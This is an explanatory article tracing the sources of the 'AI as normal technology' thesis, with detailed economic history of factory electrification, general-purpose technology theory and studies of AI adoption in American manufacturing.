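# Intellectual antecedents of the "AI as normal technology" view

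## What does "AI as normal technology" claim, and which sources do its authors name?

"AI as normal technology" is the view that artificial intelligence will change society roughly as electricity and the internet did, deeply and over decades, with people and institutions still in control. Arvind Narayanan, a professor of computer science at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor, then a doctoral candidate there, named the view in a 15,000-word essay, "AI as Normal Technology", which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. They had earlier written *AI Snake Oil*, a 2024 book about dubious and harmful uses of AI, and a newsletter of the same name. After the essay drew far more attention than they expected, they renamed the newsletter after it and began turning the essay into a second book.

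The word "normal" has caused a good deal of confusion. It does not mean minor. In a follow-up that September, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, wrote that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been the better title, except that it would not have told readers what they were arguing against. Their target is what they call the superintelligence worldview, in which AI is something like a new species: autonomous, potentially far more capable than people, and therefore dangerous above all because nobody may be able to control it. They associate this worldview with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and, more recently, with *AI 2027*, a scenario of imminent superintelligence that came out two weeks before their essay. (The timing was a coincidence.)

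### The claims

Narayanan and Kapoor present "AI is normal technology" as a description of today's AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat AI. Evidence can count against the description and the prediction. The prescription also depends on policy goals, so it could still hold if the prediction proved partly wrong.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that the large economic and social effects of AI will take decades, even if AI research does not slow down. They argue that benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, and that deployment depends on safety testing, users' habits, the structure of organisations, and the law. If these set the pace, faster research brings the effects forward only a little. Many readers had warmed to this view after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them in 2025. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor told these readers that they had probably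 misunderstood it, because neither a weak model release nor a breakthrough the next day would be evidence for or against the thesis.

Narayanan and Kapoor discuss control in terms of power, meaning the ability to modify one's environment, rather than intelligence. Modern humans differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate because of their knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think the relevant comparison is between AI alone and people working with AI. They accept that AI capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, but deny that capable systems must end up with power. People who hold the superintelligence view tend to think it hopeless to keep power from a sufficiently capable system, so they try to give it the right goals (the project known as alignment). Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the effort into withholding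 power, using ordinary engineering methods such as audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and "least privilege", the security rule that a system gets access only to what its task requires. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of specifying what AI should do and checking that it does it.

"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. It makes the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interest. It argues that human performance at both tasks is already near the limit of what is achievable.

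"AI as Normal Technology" treats catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts against its developers' or users' intentions with disastrous results, as a "speculative" risk. Here "speculative" means that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero, and that further research could settle the question. The paper gives more weight to inequality, mass surveillance, job losses in particular occupations and the concentration of power, all of which have precedents in the history of technology. It therefore favours resilience, meaning a society's capacity to absorb harm and keep functioning. It opposes nonproliferation, or limiting the number of people and firms that can obtain powerful AI, on the grounds that this is unenforceable and leaves everyone dependent on a few points of failure. The paper acknowledges that its approach is a gamble, because some measures that build resilience,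 such as releasing models openly, might make a superintelligence harder to control if one ever arrived.

Narayanan and Kapoor set out to state a worldview rather than answer every objection to it. They leave out military AI, give a median outcome without probabilities, and decline to look past the world they describe. They later conceded, in a footnote to the guide, that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if someone achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the methods that produce AI and each round speeds the next. The following summer, Narayanan (2026) put this condition in the main text of *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine-learning researchers, where he defended the framework "unless and until" such a discontinuity occurs. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation to study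 such questions in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They still held that human and organisational change sets the pace more than progress in capabilities does, and added that institutions need serious reform to keep providing stability.

### Four stages

Much of the argument turns on four words that everyday speech uses loosely. Narayanan and Kapoor define them as follows:

- **Invention** is the development of new AI methods.
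- **Innovation** is the making of products and applications from those methods.
- **Adoption** is one person's, team's or firm's decision to use a technology.
- **Diffusion** is the wider social process by which use spreads and deepens, sometimes with changes to firms, norms and laws along the way.

Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, an undated set of slides for a World Bank conference, follows one case all the way through. The invention is the large language model, a system that learns from vast amounts of text and can produce both prose and computer code. Somebody then builds a code editor around such a model, and that is innovation. A person with no great skill at programming decides to use the editor to make a simple app, which is adoption. For the last stage the slides offer only the words "extreme personalization". Presumably this means a world in which people routinely have software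 made for their own needs, and in which the software business has rearranged itself to suit. (The slides treat adoption as the early part of diffusion and give the later part the name "adaptation", but the sequence is the same.)

Separating the stages matters because each has its own measure and its own obstacles. Benchmarks, standard tests of what a model can do, measure invention. "Uplift" studies, which compare people working with and without a tool, measure whether the code editor is any good. Surveys show how many people have taken it up, and only economic statistics show whether anything larger has changed. A high benchmark score is therefore evidence about the language model but very little evidence about the software industry. The obstacles also differ: researchers may herd around the same few ideas; a model that can usually write working code may still fail too often to sell; users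 have to learn what to trust it with; and a firm may have to reorganise before it gains much. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the stages feed back into one another. Developers learn how to improve a product from its use, so slow adoption also holds back innovation.

"AI as Normal Technology" calls AI a general-purpose technology, meaning one that is used across most of the economy, keeps improving, and leads its users to innovate further.

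### What the authors acknowledge

Near the end of the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say they assume AI is similar enough to past technologies that "well-established patterns, such as diffusion theory" should apply to it unless specific evidence shows otherwise. Much of their argument depends on this assumption, but they do not defend it at length. Its support has to come from older research on technology, so it matters which research they drew on and how confidently we can identify it.

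Evidence of influence comes in four grades. The strongest is a statement by the authors that they took an idea from a particular source. The next is a citation for a particular claim, which shows that they used a work, though they may have already held the idea and gone looking for support. Comments on drafts are weaker because they show only that two people were in contact. Resemblance is the weakest, since it may only mean that both parties were exposed to the same ideas.

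Very little reaches the top grade. The clearest statement is in another footnote in the September guide, where Narayanan and Kapoor say that their framework is "adapted from the classic diffusion-of-innovations theory", the body of research on how new practices and products spread. They add there that recent writers such as Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies technology and national power, also influenced it. The credit to diffusion theory fits Narayanan's talks, since both the World Bank slides and the 2026 keynote introduce the four stages under the heading "Applying diffusion-of-innovations theory to AI".

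In *at a glance*, an index to their newsletter, Narayanan and Kapoor also count three of their own pieces from 2024 among the "foundational" ones. These cover the unreliability of probability estimates for AI catastrophe, why safety is not a property of a model, and the effects of openly released models. The arguments in these pieces reappear in the later essay, so part of the view grew out of disputes over AI policy that had little to do with the history of technology.

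Narayanan and Kapoor name most of their other sources in citations. Their claim that diffusion takes decades relies on "The dynamo and the computer", a 1990 article by the economic historian Paul David about the slow payoff from electrifying factories. They cite it twice, each time beside a BBC article on the same subject by the journalist Tim Harford. They cite Ding's 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* three times, and in the text they credit Ding with showing that countries differ greatly in their capacity to spread innovations through the economy. Their case for slow diffusion opens with *Against Predictive Optimization*, a 2023 paper they wrote with others. The paper covers about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, most of which used decades-old statistical techniques.

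Narayanan and Kapoor support the idea that some human forecasting is already close to its limit with a 2020 study by the sociologist Matthew Salganik and many collaborators on how poorly anyone could predict the course of people's lives. They cite Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson's *Power and Progress*, a history of who gains from new technology, once in the notes to the introduction and again beside a passage on the miseries of the Industrial Revolution. For the policy of resilience, they take both the definition and a comparison of four ways to govern new technologies from a 2017 law review article by Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens, who had borrowed part of the definition from research on ecosystems.

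These citations may not show where the ideas came from. In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor observe that the AI safety camp has much older intellectual roots than theirs, and say that much of their own work aims "to put normalist thinking on firmer intellectual footing". They also believe that many people already held some version of the view without having spelled it out. Writers who want firmer footing for a view they already hold will reasonably look for scholarship that supports it, so Narayanan and Kapoor may have held the view before they turned to David or to Acemoglu and Johnson for support.

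The acknowledgements are limited evidence of influence, because feedback can also come from opponents. Ding and Salganik both commented on drafts, which makes it likelier that the essay represents their work fairly. But so did Ajeya Cotra, whom Narayanan and Kapoor list in the guide among the people they have debated who hold the superintelligence worldview. This matters little for Ding, whose influence is already established by the guide and the citations. For Salganik, the citation is better evidence than the acknowledgement.

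The notes to "AI as Normal Technology" do not cite Everett Rogers, the sociologist whose *Diffusion of Innovations* is the standard work in that field, although the essay names the theory and its authors later said they had adapted it. The notes also omit Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, the economists who worked out the theory of general-purpose technologies in the 1990s, although the essay uses their term from its first paragraph. Most probably both traditions reached the essay second-hand. The economics probably came through Ding's book, and the basic vocabulary of diffusion research had long been in common use by 2025. This is an inference, since the authors have not said what they read and may have read works they did not cite. Ideas that are passed on second-hand can lose the conditions their originators attached to them, so someone who wants to know when diffusion is slow,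 or when the benefits of a general-purpose technology arrive late, will have to go back to the original works.

Later acknowledgements should not be read back into the 2025 essay. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) trace the idea that AI can extend human work as well as replace it to the history of computer science, especially the study of human-computer interaction. This view is related to the essay's, but Narayanan set it out with a different co-author. In the essay itself, Narayanan and Kapoor draw on that field more narrowly, for ways to keep an automated system under control, such as making its actions reversible.

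| Source | What it supports in the essay | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-of-innovations theory | The four stages; the expectation that AI will follow earlier patterns | Authors say so, but cite no work by Rogers |
| Ding | Slow diffusion; differences between countries in spreading technology | Authors say so; cited; commented on drafts |
| The authors' earlier work | Slow uptake in consequential decisions; doubts about risk estimates and model-level safety | Authors say so; cited |
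| David | The decades-long delay before electrification paid off | Cited |
| Salganik and collaborators | Limits to forecasting | Cited; Salganik commented on drafts |
| Acemoglu and Johnson | The social costs of past technological change | Cited |
| Marchant and Stevens | Resilience as a policy | Cited, with their definition quoted |
| Bresnahan and Trajtenberg | AI as a general-purpose technology | Resemblance only |

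## Why did electric motors take decades to raise factory productivity?

Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example of slow diffusion is the electrification of American factories. They took it from Paul David, who had set out to explain computers. Narayanan used it again in the World Bank slides as a model of how organisations change around a new technology.

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists came to call this the productivity paradox, or the Solow paradox. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity compares output with labour and capital together, so it rises when firms get more out of the same hours and machines. In *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, David (2000) estimated that American total factor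 productivity grew about 1.4% a year from 1890 to 1966, but only 0.04% a year from 1966 to 1989, when firms bought a great many computers.

Some economists thought that the statistics missed much of what computers did, such as letting people book a flight at any hour. Others thought that enthusiasts had oversold computers, which were still a small part of all business equipment. David thought that the payoff was real but would take a long time, and went looking for a precedent. David (1989), in *Computer And Dynamo*, found one in electric power and urged economists to think about the computer over a suitably long period. "The Dynamo and the Computer" is the short version that came out the following year. (A dynamo is a generator, but David uses the word for electric power technology as a whole.)

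### From one engine to a motor on every machine

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine 1983) is the best account of what happened inside the factories, and draws on engineering journals and the proceedings of technical societies. Before electricity, a central water wheel or steam engine powered the whole factory. It turned metal shafts about three inches thick, which hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion from these "line shafts" to shorter shafts and then down to the machines.

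Machines therefore had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order in which the work was done. The whole system ran all day even if only a few machines were in use, and turning the shafts took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. If the engine or a main shaft broke, production stopped in a whole room or in the whole factory. The holes that let belts pass between floors could also let a fire spread. Workers spent a good deal of time filling oilers and tightening belts.

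Manufacturers probably began driving machinery with electric motors in 1883. At first the motor only replaced the steam engine, while the building, the layout and most of the daily work stayed the same. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms through shafts and belts. Small workshops could buy electricity for less than it cost to run a small steam engine, and mills could use water power from some distance away. Clothing makers and printers liked the cleanliness and steady speed. But large plants with good steam engines could still drive their machines more cheaply with steam. Keeping the shafts was a reasonable choice, since owners already had them, knew their faults, and needed to change only the power source. A shoe factory in Maine ran this way until 1962.

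In the 1890s some manufacturers adopted "group drive", dividing their machines into groups and giving each group its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's works at Schenectady, probably the first large example, had 43 motors spread over perhaps 40 shops. One department could work overtime without turning every shaft in the building, and coal use typically fell by 20–25%. Firms could also lay out their factories more freely, because wires go round corners more easily than belts. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory with six wings at right angles to the main building, which would have been very awkward to drive from a central shaft. Firms brought related operations together in specialised departments. Many also paid less for fire insurance, since the walls and floors no longer needed holes for belts.

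With unit drive, each machine had its own motor and the shafts disappeared. This sometimes almost doubled the efficiency of the power system at full load, and idle machines used no power. But it needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to handle its machine's heaviest load. Roofs no longer had to support heavy shafting, so builders could make them lighter and add skylights, and cranes could travel overhead. Factories could arrange machines in the order of the work. The US Government Printing Office added forty presses without enlarging its floor. Workers had cleaner air and better light, and operators could change a machine's speed without leaving their work to shift a belt.

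The main benefit of electric drive was greater output. Energy savings mattered little, because fuel or purchased electricity made up between 0.5% and 3% of the cost of a product, so halving it would have saved 1.5% at most. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a Columbia University professor, summarized manufacturers' reports that electric drive often raised output by 20–30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and workforce. In the same discussion, the superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said that electric drive would have been worth installing even if it had used several times as much power as shafts and belts.

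### The slow decades and the fast one

Electric motors provided less than 5% of the capacity to drive factory machinery in 1899 and about 78% in 1929. Devine compared this growth with the economist John Kendrick's indexes for American manufacturing, in which 1879 equals 100.

| | 1899 | 1909 | 1919 | 1929 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric share of factory drive | under 5% | about 25% | 53% | 78% |
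| Hours worked | 184.4 | 255.5 | 320.4 | 304.9 |
| Capital | 385.5 | 715.8 | 1,222.4 | 1,315.8 |
| Output | 269.6 | 425.5 | 598.0 | 980.4 |
| Output per hour | 146.2 | 166.5 | 186.6 | 321.5 |
| Output per unit of capital | 69.9 | 59.4 | 48.9 | 74.5 |

Labour productivity is output divided by hours. For 1919 that is 598.0 ÷ 320.4, which gives an index of 186.6 (1879 = 100). The index rose from 166.5 in 1909 to 186.6 in 1919, a gain of 12%, or about 1.1% a year. By 1929 it had reached 321.5, a gain of 72% in ten years, or about 5.6% a year.

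The more revealing figure is output per unit of capital, which rose by 52% in the 1920s after falling for forty years. Factories made 64% more goods that decade with 5% fewer hours of labour and 8% more capital, so they must have been using both labour and machinery better. If owners had only been buying machines to replace workers, each worker would have produced more, but each dollar's worth of machinery would have produced less.

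The electric share of factory power rose by about 28 percentage points between 1909 and 1919 and by about 25 points in the following decade, yet productivity took off only in the second decade, so buying motors was clearly not enough. Devine's explanation is that unit drive became the usual system only after the First World War. Nobody collected figures on which system factories used, so Devine inferred the date from engineers' long arguments over the merits of group drive, the slow redesign of machine tools to take their own motors, and the late arrival of public electricity supply.

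*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) gives this explanation some firmer support. David and Wright found that capital productivity tended to rise more in industries that electrified further, and that this relationship grew stronger during the 1920s. They also checked annual figures to make sure the jump in productivity was not just a recovery from the war.

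Whether the change was slow depends partly on the starting point. It took about 45 years from the first factory motors. Devine called it perhaps the most rapid and complete energy transition of the period.

### David's reasons for the delay

Old factories lasted a long time. A plant designed around steam and shafts was still serviceable in 1910, and tearing it down to install unit drive rarely paid. Owners often added motors to the existing plant instead. This added capital without changing the layout, which may be one reason capital productivity kept falling.

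Electricity was also expensive at first, and many factories had no public supply. David calculated that its real price fell by only 1.3% a year between 1892 and 1902. Over the next ten years it fell by 6.8% a year, and from 1912 to 1920 by 10% a year. Factories bought the power for 36% of their motor capacity in 1909 and 57% in 1919. Better turbines helped, and so did a political change that largely freed utilities from regulation by individual towns, which made it easier to build large regional networks.

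Manufacturers then had to learn how to design a factory without shafts. In 1904 an engineer still complained that nobody had designed the motor and the machine tool for each other. The Detroit Edison Company announced in 1905 that it would lend motors to manufacturers and provide free engineering help, since the gains did not come automatically. According to David, such a technology needs complementary investments, including new skills, forms of organisation, regulations and habits of mind, which he expects to take "decades, rather than years".

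Part of the delay arose because a technology must spread to many factories before its gains show up in national statistics. Suppose a new system raises a factory's output by 25%. If factories responsible for 4% of production adopt it, total output rises by 1%, which would be hard to notice. David showed algebraically that a cost-saving technology has its greatest effect on productivity growth only after adoption passes 50%. Electric drive reached that point around the end of the First World War.

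Some changes of power source require less reorganisation. According to Devine, American manufacturers who replaced water wheels with steam engines kept much the same factories and methods. But IMF (2025) notes that steam power meant moving workers into factories, and reports the economic historian Nicholas Crafts's finding that the gains from steam came only after 1830. The length of the delay therefore depends on both the technology and what it replaces.

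### What else happened in the 1920s

David himself came to think that electricity was only part of the explanation. He and the economic historian Gavin Wright noted that productivity growth accelerated in 13 of 14 groups of manufacturing industries, which a few lucky inventions could not explain. They looked for causes that affected almost every factory and found two, the shift to electric factories and the end of mass immigration from Europe.

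More than a million immigrants a year arrived in the United States in the decade before 1914. The war interrupted this flow, and new laws in the early 1920s ended it. After 1920 the hourly wage of industrial workers, relative to general prices, was 50–70% higher than it had been ten years earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, and workers changed jobs less often. David and Wright think that these labour changes and factory electrification each made the other more valuable. An electrified plant with a fast flow of materials was easy to disrupt, so it needed reliable, experienced people, and expensive labour gave owners a reason to redesign the plant. Investment was also high in the 1920s, and Henry Ford had been unusually open about how to run an assembly line.

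Britain makes a useful comparison because it had the same technology but a different labour market. Total factor productivity in British manufacturing grew by 0.6% a year before the First World War and by 1.9% a year between 1924 and 1937. Capital productivity rose in every group of industries, much as in the United States. Once British factories began to electrify, they did so faster because they could copy what Americans had learned, and they had roughly caught up by the end of the 1930s. Yet their productivity growth never came near the American rate of more than 5% a year.

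David and Wright attribute much of this difference to management and schooling. American employers could hire large numbers of high-school graduates, whom they valued more for being easy to train than for their technical knowledge. In Britain, apprenticeships were in decline and little had replaced them. British industry also lost export markets in the 1920s and suffered from an overvalued pound, which complicates the comparison. Still, it suggests that electric motors would have had a smaller effect in America without the change in the labour market.

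### Evidence from individual factories

National averages cannot show whether the factories that electrified were the ones that became more productive. Earlier historians had to rely on averages because the government destroyed the factory-level census records for the period. Damron (2025), in *Gains from Factory Electrification*, instead used reports that manufacturers made to the state of North Carolina. The reports cover 714 cotton mills between 1905 and 1926, when the share of mills using electricity rose from 5% to 83%.

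Well-run mills might be both more productive and quicker to electrify, so Damron followed the same mills over time and compared the change in those that switched with the change in those that did not. Electrification raised labour productivity by about 10% and total factor productivity by about 9%. Mills that electrified installed more spindles and more horsepower per worker, but this accounted for little of the gain. They did not run more night shifts or, as far as the records show, make better cloth. Because the reports do not describe the layout of the mills, Damron concludes by elimination that most of the benefit came from rearranging the factory.

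A second comparison supports the idea. Mills that ran entirely on electricity were about 10% more productive per worker than mills without electricity, while mills that combined it with steam or water had almost no advantage. This evidence is weaker because it compares different mills, and the fully electric ones may have been better in other ways.

Damron found that mills running on steam were more likely to switch to electricity than those with cheap water power. Across other industries, factories within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to have electricity, and so were factories owned by corporations, mostly because corporations had more capital. The great majority of new mills used electricity after 1915. Of the 136 that opened after 1919, only 19 did not use it. Some of the 19 had taken over an old factory, and others were in towns where no mill had electricity.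 A mill's productivity before the switch did not predict when it would switch, which makes it less likely that the slow adopters were simply badly run.

These results are hard to reconcile with one sentence in "AI as Normal Technology", where Narayanan and Kapoor write that the delay was more than inertia, because factory owners found that electrification brought no substantial gains in efficiency. That fairly describes motors attached to the old shafts and fits the partly electrified mills, but not the mills that switched completely or the manufacturers who reported large gains by 1901. Those manufacturers were probably enthusiasts, and Damron's output figures begin only in 1912, so the typical owner of 1895 may well have seen little benefit. By the 1910s, at least, many owners seem to have gone without electricity because they lacked the money or a nearby supply, or did not want to scrap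 a working plant.

The distinction matters for the essay's argument because money and infrastructure will do little to speed up the gains from a technology if a whole industry must first learn to reorganise around it. Cheaper finance or a better network could shorten the delay considerably if the gains are already there for anyone who can pay and get connected. Electrification went through both situations, roughly one after the other.

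Damron's figures also leave much of the 1920s surge unexplained. The electric share of factory drive rose by about 25 percentage points during the decade. If factories providing a quarter of output had each gained 10%, average productivity would have risen by about 2.5%, but it rose by 72%. Other industries may have gained more than cotton mills, and factories that already had electricity could gain again by moving from group drive to unit drive. Even so, in the published estimates Damron cites, including David's own from 1990, electrification accounts for between a quarter and a half of the decade's growth in manufacturing's total factor productivity.

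### Did computers follow the same path?

David thought that firms' use of personal computers in the 1980s resembled factory owners' earlier use of group drive. Many companies used their new computers as terminals for the large central computers they already had. Letters and reports looked better, but offices kept working in much the same way. Cheap general-purpose machines also replaced equipment designed for particular tasks, such as dedicated word processors, which might have improved those tasks more directly.

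The economist Jack Triplett objected that the analogy between computers and electric motors was useless, because the price of computing had fallen so much faster than the price of electricity ever did. David disputed the figures, arguing in part that bloated software was using up much of the extra speed. His better reply was that the pace of electrification had depended on how hard it was to change everything around the motor, not on price, and he expected the same of computers.

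But David was cautious about the comparison. Electric motors took 25 years to go from about 0.5% to 38% of factory drive, and he estimated that computers made a similar advance within business equipment in 18 years. The match was closer if he counted only the motors that drove individual tools and machinery, but he warned that such matches are usually coincidence. He concluded from the history that it was too early in 1990 to be disappointed with computers, but not that a productivity surge was bound to come, or when. He saw "nothing foreordained" about the process, because it depended on decisions that firms and governments had yet to make.

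When David finished that paper in January 2000, American labour productivity had been growing faster for a few years, and most academic economists were waiting to see whether that would last. Growth did surge, running at roughly double its earlier rate from the mid-1990s until about 2004, and then fell back to about its earlier rate.

A technology can succeed even if the surge in productivity growth it brings fades. Baily, Byrne and colleagues explain in *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (2025) that an invention such as the light bulb raises productivity growth while people are adopting it. Once everyone has it, growth returns to normal, but output per hour stays permanently higher. The surge from electrification also faded. Total factor productivity growth in American manufacturing dropped from about 5% a year in the 1920s to about 2% a year between 1929 and 1937. That was still well above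 the rate before 1909, and David and Wright see the 1920s as the start of a period of high growth that lasted into the 1970s. No comparable period followed the computer surge in the fifteen years after 2004.

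## What is a general-purpose technology, and must it pay off slowly?

Electric motors and computers both spread through most of the economy, and both took a long time to show up in productivity statistics. In the early 1990s economists began to build theories of what such technologies have in common. The delay might apply to AI too if it follows from something general, but there is less reason to expect it again if it came from conditions specific to electrification, such as leather belts and old factory buildings.

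The theory starts with Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1995. Two of their three criteria for a general-purpose technology are wide use and continued improvement. Such a technology spreads widely because it performs a basic function that many industries need. The steam engine supplied rotary motion, and semiconductors supply binary logic. The third criterion is "innovational complementarities", which means that when the technology improves, its users gain more from innovating in their own products and methods, and when users innovate, improving the technology becomes more profitable.

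Most of the theory depends on the third criterion. A manufacturer that buys an electric motor has to redesign the factory to get much of the benefit, whereas a household that buys a cheaper light bulb gets the full benefit immediately. The theories differ mainly on who makes complementary investments like the factory redesign and what those investments cost.

### Why both sides invest too little

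Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model has one industry that makes the technology and several that apply it. In their main example, semiconductors, the chipmaker decides how good to make its chips and what to charge for them, and each application industry decides how much to spend on improving its own products. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg assume that a higher chip quality, *z*, raises the return on an additional unit of an application industry's own technology, *T*.

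Suppose a better chip would cost $10 million to design, and would raise the chipmaker's profits by $6 million and its customers' profits by $9 million. The improvement is worth $15 million, but the chipmaker would lose $4 million on it and so would not design it. Raising the price of chips to capture more of the customers' gain does not solve the problem, because customers would then buy fewer chips and have less reason to design products around them.

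The customers' investments also benefit other firms. A carmaker that develops an electronic ignition system enlarges the market for chips, which gives the chipmaker a reason to improve them. Better chips help telephone makers too, but the carmaker earns nothing from that gain and ignores it when deciding how much to spend. The chipmaker and its customers therefore all invest less than would be best for them as a group.

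This can delay growth as well as reduce it. Suppose the chipmaker and the carmaker must each invest $5 million, and each earns $8 million if both invest but only $2 million if the other doesn't. Both would profit by investing together, but either would lose $3 million by investing alone, so each may wait for the other. Contracts are a poor remedy because nobody can specify an invention that does not exist yet. In Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model, where the two sides take turns innovating, progress is slower the harder it is for each side to foresee what the other will do.

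A large, dependable customer can break the deadlock. The American military and space programmes did this for early semiconductors by buying them in quantity when few commercial firms would. A company that both makes the technology and applies it keeps more of the total benefit, as AI companies do when they sell coding tools built on their own models. In this theory, the length of the delay therefore depends a good deal on who buys the technology and how industries are organised.

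### Sowing and reaping

Elhanan Helpman and Trajtenberg turned the idea into a model of the whole economy in *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap* (1994). A new general-purpose technology is of little use until people have developed enough inputs that work with it, such as machines, components or programs. Developing these inputs takes workers away from producing goods with the old technology, so output and productivity grow slowly or even fall in the first phase. Growth picks up in the second phase, once there are enough compatible inputs for producers to switch. Then another new technology arrives and the cycle begins again.

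During the stall in this model, the economy actually produces fewer goods because some of its people are working on something that will pay off only later. Helpman and Trajtenberg thought that the record of electrification, and perhaps of computers, might support this pattern. They did not derive analytically how the economy's path varies, so they ran simulations over a wide range of assumptions.

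In the first model, the whole economy switches together. In Helpman and Trajtenberg's *Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (1996), industries adopt one after another, and each adoption sets off its own two-phase cycle before sustained growth begins. They applied this version to the transistor to see what distinguished the industries that adopted it early from those that adopted it late. The 1996 model is closer to what happened with electric motors, which some industries had good reason to buy long before others did.

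Even the two standard examples, electricity and information technology, do not match very well. *General Purpose Technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2005) compared how the American economy reacted to each. The economy adopted electricity more broadly, while information technology seemed technologically more revolutionary and came with a deeper productivity slowdown. If the initial slowdown can vary this much between two technologies in one country, its depth would be hard to predict for a third.

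### The productivity J-curve

Some of the stall may be an error of measurement. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, start from the equation that economists use to account for growth:

growth in output = (capital's share of output × growth in capital) + (labour's share of output × growth in labour) + growth in total factor productivity

Statisticians can't observe productivity directly, so they calculate it as whatever is left over after accounting for capital and labour. Any mistake in measuring output, capital or labour therefore ends up in the productivity figure.

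General-purpose technologies make one such mistake likely. When a firm retrains its staff, rewrites its procedures or works out a new way to organise production, the result will be useful for years. Accountants mostly record the wages as a cost but don't record the result as an asset. These unrecorded assets are called intangible capital.

Take a firm with 100 workers, no machines, and $10 million of output a year. In the first year after it adopts a new technology, it moves 10 workers from making goods to redesigning how everyone works. Suppose the new design is worth the $1 million of output the firm gave up for it, lasts indefinitely, and should earn an ordinary return of 10% a year. In the second year, all 100 workers are making goods again, and they make more than they did before the redesign.

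| | Before | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers making goods | 100 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Workers redesigning the work | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Goods produced | $10m | $9m | $11m | $11m |
| Intangible capital created | 0 | $1m | 0 | 0 |
| Productivity growth, as measured | | −10% | +22% | 0% |
| Productivity growth, counting the intangible capital | | 0% | +9% | 0% |

The firm appears to become 10% less productive in Year 1, although the same 100 workers have produced $9 million of goods and a $1 million asset. In Year 2 it appears to become 22% more productive (11 ÷ 9), but the true improvement is smaller. Total production, including the asset, rises from $10 million to $11 million, and $100,000 of this increase is the ordinary return on the asset. The remaining $900,000 is a gain of 9%.

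On a graph, the error in measured productivity growth dips below zero and later rises above it, roughly in the shape of a J. The error disappears when investment and the stock of intangible capital settle into a steady pattern, even if the firm keeps investing. Over the two years in the example, measured growth is 10% and true growth is 9%, so the error is mainly in the timing of the gain.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used stock market values to estimate the missing capital. If a company buys $10 million of computers and its market value rises by $30 million, they attribute the other $20 million to the training and reorganisation that accompanied the computers. In the published version, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) calculated that American total factor productivity was 15.9% above the official level by the end of 2017 once they included intangibles related to computer hardware and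 software.

This method assumes that investors value companies correctly and that the value it attributes to intangible capital really comes from that capital. But share prices also rise when investors expect a company to face little competition, or when they are too excited about a technology. The calculation would count some of that increase as intangible capital.

A more basic difficulty is that a failed technology would also produce the first half of the J, because firms would spend money on it and output would disappoint. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledged that the promise of recent technology might be unfounded, and offered the J-curve as an explanation for part of the productivity slowdown of the 2010s. Weak productivity growth cannot confirm that a J-curve is under way without evidence of the complementary investments or of the later rise.

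### AI in American factories

Some evidence of this kind now exists for AI. McElheran, Yang and colleagues worked with the US Census Bureau on questions for a mandatory survey of manufacturing plants in 2021 (*The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, 2025). In their sample of about 28,500 plants, managers reported whether they used AI in six business functions, including quality control and equipment maintenance, and whether they used particular technologies such as machine vision.

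In *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that about 23% of plants used some form of AI, but that on average plants relied on it for only about 8% of production. Most of the plants that used AI already had cloud computing and software for predictive analysis. In the survey, 43% of managers named cost as a reason for delaying or avoiding AI, 28% saw no use for it, and 12% said their plant lacked expertise.

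The researchers combined the answers into an index of AI use and estimated how plants' results differed when the index was one standard deviation higher. Before any adjustments, plants that used more AI produced about 10% more value. But large plants in certain industries both used more AI and produced more, and the difference vanished once the researchers allowed for size and industry. When they also allowed for management, age, machinery and buildings, total factor productivity was 1.3% lower in plants with more AI.

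Plants that choose AI may still differ in ways the survey missed, so McElheran and colleagues also followed about 55,000 firms from 2012 to 2017, assuming that almost none had used AI in 2012. Productivity in firms that adopted more AI fell by about 2% relative to the others.

Their third estimate is much larger, a productivity loss of about 44%. Managers who do not think their plant lacks AI expertise are somewhat more likely to use AI, and McElheran and colleagues argue that this opinion should have no other connection with how well the plant runs. They therefore used it as an "instrument", a factor that nudges some plants towards AI more or less at random. They attribute the loss only to marginal adopters, plants that would not have used AI if their managers had thought expertise was lacking, and estimate that these make up about 3% of the sample. In an April 2025 version of the paper,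 they reported a loss of around 60 percentage points. Much of the difference probably comes from the units, because the later version's estimate is −0.587 on a logarithmic scale, which converts to a fall of 44%.

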